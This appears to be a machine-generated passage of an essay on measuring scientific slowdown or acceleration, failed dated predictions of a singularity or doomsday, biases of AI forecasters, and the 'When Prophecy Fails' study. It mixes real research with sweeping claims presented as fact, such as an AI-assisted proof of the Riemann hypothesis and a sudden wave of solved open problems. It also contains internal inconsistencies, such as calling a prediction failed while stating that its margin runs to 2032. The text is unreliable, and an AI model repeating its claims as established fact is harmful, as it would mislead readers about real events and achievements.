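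His comparison is a reminder that better computers do not transform everything else at the same speed, but it depends on which inventions come to mind. One reader who initially agreed with him tried to list the changes since about 1957 and ended up with dozens, from container shipping to pacemakers.

The one statistic Nordmann gave was that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's life. Infant mortality in the United States fell by about 75 percent between 1956 and 2008, from 26 deaths per 1,000 births to fewer than 7. Progress hardly slowed in percentage terms, but far fewer lives remained to be saved, so the later improvement made less difference to most families.

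The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured the effort behind progress in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity so that

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the mid-2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, had therefore fallen by a factor of about 18. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) found similar declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

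This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, but each transistor was a much smaller share of the total. Percentages are the right measure for testing whether exponential growth can continue. The study is strong evidence that such growth does not sustain itself. The doublings continued because companies kept hiring more researchers.

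Park, Leahey and Funk looked for a different kind of decline in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They used an index that depends on how later authors cite a paper:

disruption = (A − B)/(A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. The index is close to 1 if most later authors stop citing the older work, and close to −1 if they cite the old and new work together. The average index for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010.

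Critics found that gaps in the data could produce much of this decline. When a database has no references for a paper, B and C are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in older records. Holst, Algaba, Tori and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), argued that these false scores explain the decline. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they removed those records. For patents, Macher, Rutzer and Weder calculated in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) that 88 percent of the decline came from leaving out citations to patents granted before 1976.

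Authors also cite more works than they used to, which raises B and C even if science has not changed, so the size of any real decline is uncertain. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of papers and patents grew. Their data stop at 2010, so they cannot show whether anything changed in 2012.

### Evidence that progress is speeding up

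The clearest recent acceleration is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's AI.

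Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, compared with less than one a year before. At that pace the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months, and the rate would then fall to zero however quickly mathematics was advancing. A fixed list can therefore show a surge, but not exponential or hyperbolic growth for long.

Many less famous problems were also solved. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a statement by giving a case where it fails. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

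A few months earlier, the acceleration was much harder to see. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an analysis from August, said that discovery had probably accelerated in mathematics but that the change was difficult to measure. It drew partly on a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians solved just under two of these a year from 2019 to 2025, and there were three solutions or partial solutions in the first part of 2026.

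The number of solved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős began to rise in 2024. The reasons are unclear, though part of the rise came from better record-keeping. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking these problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

Reports of software security flaws sped up too. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. For the web browser Firefox, the number rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws reported was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used was only 10 percent higher. Attackers may take months or years to use a new flaw,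 and many of the additional flaws may be minor. In the file-transfer program curl, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

The August analysis found no clear acceleration in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, had improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, became only about 1.4 times as fast over four releases from 2022 to 2025, whereas some similar programs had once doubled in speed every year. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, so public records could miss some progress. For example, METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that AI research has sped up there.

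### How both can be right

The two sets of findings mostly cover different periods. Huebner's data end in 2003, Park's in 2010 and Bloom's in the mid-2010s, while the surges in mathematics and software security date from 2026. A long slowdown followed by a recent acceleration in some fields would fit both sets. That pattern would not make 2012 the turning point, because mathematics sped up about fourteen years later.

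They also measure different things. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, total progress can speed up while each new idea becomes harder to find, provided that research effort grows faster than productivity falls. If productivity halves every 13 years, effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Companies and universities managed this for decades by hiring more people, but AI can add research effort much faster.

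AI may also have reversed the fall in productivity in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $1,000, the total was $4 million, or about $11,000 per result, which is about two months' pay for a postdoctoral researcher in the United States. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the model, but many other users share that cost.

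This may not carry over to other fields. Proofs and software flaws are quick to check, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the few that work. A new drug needs years of trials, however quickly someone thinks of it. Progress could therefore speed up sharply in mathematics while medicine continues at its old pace, and averages across the economy would hardly change at first.

Results also take time to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's 372 results, but he had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them. Until then, the results add to the count of solved problems without changing anything Nordmann would have noticed in daily life, and world output can keep growing at its usual rate.

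## Why the dated predictions failed

AlexNet made 2012 an important year for AI, but none of the people who had predicted a turning point for 2012 foresaw anything like it. The table compares the 2011 and 2012 predictions with the other main dates that people have derived from accelerating change.

| Prediction | Quantity | Curve | How the author fixed the date | Stated uncertainty | What would count as failure | Outcome by December 2026 |
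|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: 1921 | Length of phases of thought | Each phase lasts the square root of the one before | Dated one phase to 1600–1900 | None, though extending that phase to 2000 gave 2025 | Thought keeps developing | Failed |
| Calleman: 28 October 2011 | Evolution of consciousness | Nine levels, each 20 times shorter than the last | Preferred one day of the ritual calendar | None | The world becomes no less tense | Failed |
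| McKenna: 21 December 2012 | Novelty | Fractal built from the I Ching | Counted from Hiroshima, then moved to the end of the Maya cycle | None | Nothing unprecedented happens | Failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues: 13 November 2026 | World population | Hyperbola | Fitted 24 estimates | 5.5 years either way | Growth falls behind the curve | Failed |
| Korotayev: 2027–2029 | Rate of turning points | Hyperbola | Fitted two lists of events | The lists differ by two years | Change keeps speeding up afterward | Open |
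| Kurzweil: 2029 | Computing per dollar | Exponential, with shrinking doubling times | Estimated the brain's power and added time for software | A few years | No machine passes the Turing test | Open |
| Vinge: 2005–2030 | Computing power | Exponential | Took a mid-range estimate of the brain's power and allowed for software | A 25-year range | No superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030 | Open |
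| Kurzweil: 2045 | Computing per dollar | Exponential, with shrinking doubling times | Chose a threshold of a billion times human capacity | A few years | $1,000 buys far less computing than the threshold | Open, with hardware behind schedule |
| Roodman: 2047 | World output | Hyperbola with random shocks | Fitted estimates since 10,000 BCE | 16 years either way | Output has not exploded by 2063 | Open, with growth far below the curve |
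| Johansen and Sornette: 2052 | World population | Power law with oscillations | Refitted the curve to several sets of data | 10 years either way | Unclear, since they also counted a slowdown as support | Open, with growth slowing |

Adams, Calleman and McKenna used quantities that nobody can measure, and gave no margin of error. Von Foerster and his colleagues used a measurable quantity and stated a margin, which runs until the spring of 2032. Their prediction has already failed, because their equation required more than 28 billion people by 2020, far more than were alive. The margin allowed for scatter in the population estimates, but not for growth ceasing to follow the curve.

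A prediction can therefore fail well before its date, and some of those still open can be checked early in a similar way. Under Roodman's projection, for example, the world economy should be growing by about 15 percent a year in 2035. If growth is still near 3 percent then, his date of 2047 will look very unlikely.

### Five causes of failure

World population is the clearest case of a feedback loop that broke. The acceleration ended when richer parents chose to have fewer children.

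McKenna chose the timewave's end date himself. The wave has the same shape whatever date it ends on, so he could move it to end on the winter solstice.

Meyer's test of the timewave shows how people select events to fit a date. He dropped the parallel between the murders of Caesar and Kennedy after it implied that history would end in 1995, and kept looking for pairs of events that gave a better date.

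Nobody can measure the amount of human knowledge, because it has no unit. Writers could therefore shorten its supposed doubling time from years to 12 hours, and no observation could contradict them.

Adams applied a formula beyond the range where it held. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about a thousandfold in the twentieth century, but it grew roughly sixfold.

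A careful reader could have noticed most of these faults when the predictions were published. The broken feedback loop was an exception, because in 1960 population growth was still speeding up and the estimates showed no sign of the reversal. Von Foerster and his colleagues' mistake was more useful than McKenna's because other people could learn from it how growth works.

### Why a close fit doesn't help

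Three of the failed predictions, and several of the open ones, used curves that closely matched past data. Matching the data its author used doesn't show that the causes behind a curve will continue. The population equation, for example, still gave nearly the right total long after growth had begun to slow.

A curve's match with the past is even weaker evidence if the author chose the end date or the events, because the author has already used the past to make the curve look right. Where nobody can measure the quantity, the author both draws the curve and judges that history agrees with it. Curves that agree over the known range can also diverge soon after it, as Johansen and Sornette's fits with singularities in 2040, 2050 and 2060 do.

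A better safeguard is to test a model against things it leaves out. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) propose imagining a slightly different history, changed in some respect the model ignores, and asking whether the model would still hold. They discuss Hanson's sequence of growth eras, which treats the timing of the industrial revolution as part of a regular pattern. Someone who thinks that the industrial revolution required Protestantism, and that Protestantism arose by a fluke, can't also accept Hanson's pattern. The test shows what a believer in the pattern has to assume, though not which belief is wrong. Moore's law did better because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

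The same test would have been useful in 1960. The population equation does not include how many children parents want, so a critic could have asked what would happen if they wanted two instead of five.

### Do the failures count against the open forecasts?

The dates of Vinge, Kurzweil, Roodman, and Johansen and Sornette have not passed. Whether the earlier failures make them less likely depends on what they have in common with the failed predictions. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this precise:

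new odds = old odds × P(failure, if the open forecast is right)/P(failure, if it is wrong)

McKenna's timewave, which he based on the I Ching, was almost certain to fail whether or not Vinge is right that machines will surpass people by 2030. Its failure therefore hardly changes the odds on Vinge's forecast.

The end of hyperbolic population growth matters much more for Johansen and Sornette, who fitted their curve to population. Suppose, for illustration, that a lasting slowdown had a 20 percent chance if their date was right and an 80 percent chance if it was wrong. Someone who began with even odds should, after seeing the slowdown, give their date a 20 percent chance. Johansen and Sornette could reply that they expected a slowdown near the singularity. That would bring the two probabilities closer together, but it would also make the population figures weaker support for their date.

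Roodman's date is in a similar position, because for most of history world output grew largely through population. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled the singularity but that AI might revive it. On this view, the failure of the 2026 date is evidence against extrapolating the old acceleration, but not against a new one.

Forecasters may share bad habits even when their arguments are unrelated. Armstrong and Sotala found some evidence of this among AI forecasters, which is a reason to widen the range of dates for every open forecast.

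They also object to the common argument that AI will arrive when computers reach some level of power. This argument depends on AI being the product of what they call "grind", meaning large amounts of money and ordinary work, which people can predict fairly well. It fails if AI also needs new insights, and many forecasters never showed that it doesn't. Vinge and Kurzweil at least allowed time for software development, but neither had a good way to estimate how long it would take.

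Their example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age suggested that a solution wasn't close. The proof came fourteen years later, and nobody had predicted its date from a growth curve. But it came with the help of an AI system built through years of heavy spending on computing and research. Roughly predictable work may therefore produce unpredictable insights. That makes the division between grind and insight less sharp than it seemed in 2012, and is a point in favour of Vinge and Kurzweil.

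### The habits of people who set dates

Forecasters may expect great inventions to arrive just in time to benefit from them. Kevin Kelly, who also argued that the singularity always seems near, named this suspicion the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date still within the forecaster's lifetime. Maes had listed colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and the predicted dates fell at about the time each colleague would turn seventy.

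Maes's list was only an anecdote. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a database researchers had compiled from publications since 1950. It contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI comparable to a human mind. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of them. In only 12 of those, or 22 percent, was the predicted year within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

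This is good evidence against the strict version of the law. It doesn't test the looser claim that forecasters usually expect to live to see the event, because someone who predicts that AI will arrive twenty years before their own death also fits that claim.

The best-known dates in this field also don't settle whether people tend to predict events within their own lifetimes. McKenna would have been 66 in December 2012, but von Foerster would have turned 115 on the day of his predicted doomsday. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, but he also predicts that from 2032, when he will be 84, science will extend people's lives as fast as they age, so he could expect to be alive in 2045.

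The test gave more support to a second suspicion, often expressed as a joke, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. A prediction with that date still seems important, but it is distant enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment.

| Forecasters | Dated predictions | Predictions 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

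Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' preference for this range weak evidence of a habit. They were more troubled by how closely the experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and by the fact that 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. The comparison with failed predictions is the least convincing part of this evidence, because 15 is a small sample and long-range predictions could not have failed by 2012.

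Experts had little opportunity to improve. People become good at forecasting when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes one forecast about a machine that has never existed and may wait decades to learn whether it was right. Kurzweil's lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 are valuable, however many came true, because they let other people check his method along the way. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses case studies to argue that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than experts' unaided judgement, and that all such forecasts need wider ranges.

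The midpoint of Vinge's window was 24 years after he wrote, and Kurzweil made his 2029 bet 27 years in advance. Both intervals are in or near the favoured range. Later forecasters have moved away from it. In November 2026 Patel expected AI to match the best experts within about four years, and Erdil's median date for full automation was fourteen years away. They may be responding to evidence that earlier forecasters lacked, or they may have formed a new habit of predicting shorter intervals, and at first it would be hard to tell which.

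The habit of choosing dates about twenty years ahead can make separate forecasts seem to confirm each other. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a half-joking essay, quotes a 2018 remark by the researcher Alexey Turchin that dates around 2030 to 2050 appear in many different predictions of the singularity or the end of the world. The middle of that range was then 22 years away, so forecasters who each preferred a date about twenty years ahead would have agreed just as well.

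Precise dates also spread more easily than careful ranges. According to Gibbs, MacEachern thinks most readers of the 1960 population paper got lost in the mathematics, but that the exact day it gave for doomsday was so memorable that the analysis spread with it. If the title had given a range from 2021 to 2032, newspapers would probably not have written about the paper in November 2026.

In November 2026 Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday from Wikipedia and a website called the Doomsday Scoreboard. The earliest is from AD 66–70, when a Jewish sect believed the revolt against Rome was the final battle. Earlier prophecies had no fixed dates. Dating the end became possible once people had standard calendars and thought of history as a line with an end.

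In most of the predictions God destroys the world, but people saw signs of the end in the troubles of their time. Some took the Black Death as such a sign in the 1340s. At least 19 predictions since 1945 involve nuclear war, and later ones involve computer failures in 2000 and a black hole from a particle accelerator in 2008. Shendruk concludes that doomsday dates tell us little about the future but a lot about what people feared when they made them. The 2026 date fits this well, since alarm about population was near its height in the 1960s.

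Shendruk doubts that the list of failed apocalypse predictions is anywhere near complete. The list also can't measure how well people forecast other things, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of the end of the world. Correct predictions about AI can be recorded, so the many failed apocalypse predictions are weak evidence about the AI predictions for 2029 or 2045.

Shendruk notes that today's most prominent warnings rarely come with dates. People who worry about AI instead give a probability of catastrophe, a practice Shendruk has little respect for. Giving a probability avoids false precision but makes forecasters harder to hold to account. If someone gives a 10 percent chance of disaster and none happens, the forecast may still have been sound, and only a long series of similar forecasts could show whether it was.

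### What believers do afterwards

The best-known study of a failed prophecy also concerns a prediction for 21 December. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, predicted that a great flood would strike on that day and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

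*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that Martin's group had hardly sought converts before the date. When no saucers came, Martin announced that her followers had spread so much light that the flood had been called off, and the group began to seek publicity. The book attributed this to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. It argued that committed believers who support one another relieve the discomfort by keeping their faith and trying to persuade other people.

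Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, challenged almost every part of this account after reading Festinger's unsealed papers. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) shows that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. *When Prophecy Fails* states that apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine did in September.

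The notes also show how much the researchers influenced events. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he openly doubted Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message that the flood had been cancelled only after he came back and declared that his doubts had vanished. The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in 24 volumes of later teachings.

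Kelly has strong evidence for the recruiting and the interference, since it comes from the researchers' own notes. It is less clear how completely the leaders gave up. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which sounds more like an attempt to save the prophecy than an admission that it was false. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after 1954. Gulyas also doubts that flaws in one study do much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. That is reasonable, though the theory loses its most famous example.

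Studies of other groups had already cast doubt on the claim about recruiting. A study of Pentecostals in 1962 found no increase in recruiting after a failed prophecy, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failures harmed their efforts to win converts.

Scholars still disagree about whether groups usually survive a failed prediction. J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that they do, because few religions are organised around a single prediction. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that scholars mostly study the survivors, since groups that collapse leave little behind. Even in the published cases, Kelly argues, the most common outcome is that the group dies. Kelly found that, of five groups Melton counted as survivors, two had fallen apart at once and a third had lost many members. Groups that took their date from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible,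 did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

Most people who were curious about 2012 never belonged to a group that could dissolve, so this research applies mainly to the authors. Meyer gave up on every date for the end of the timewave after his second one failed, while Calleman kept October 2011 but gave it a new meaning. Kelly counts a belief as surviving only if people still hold the original prophecy or a reinterpretation of it. By that standard, Calleman's belief survived and Meyer's did not.
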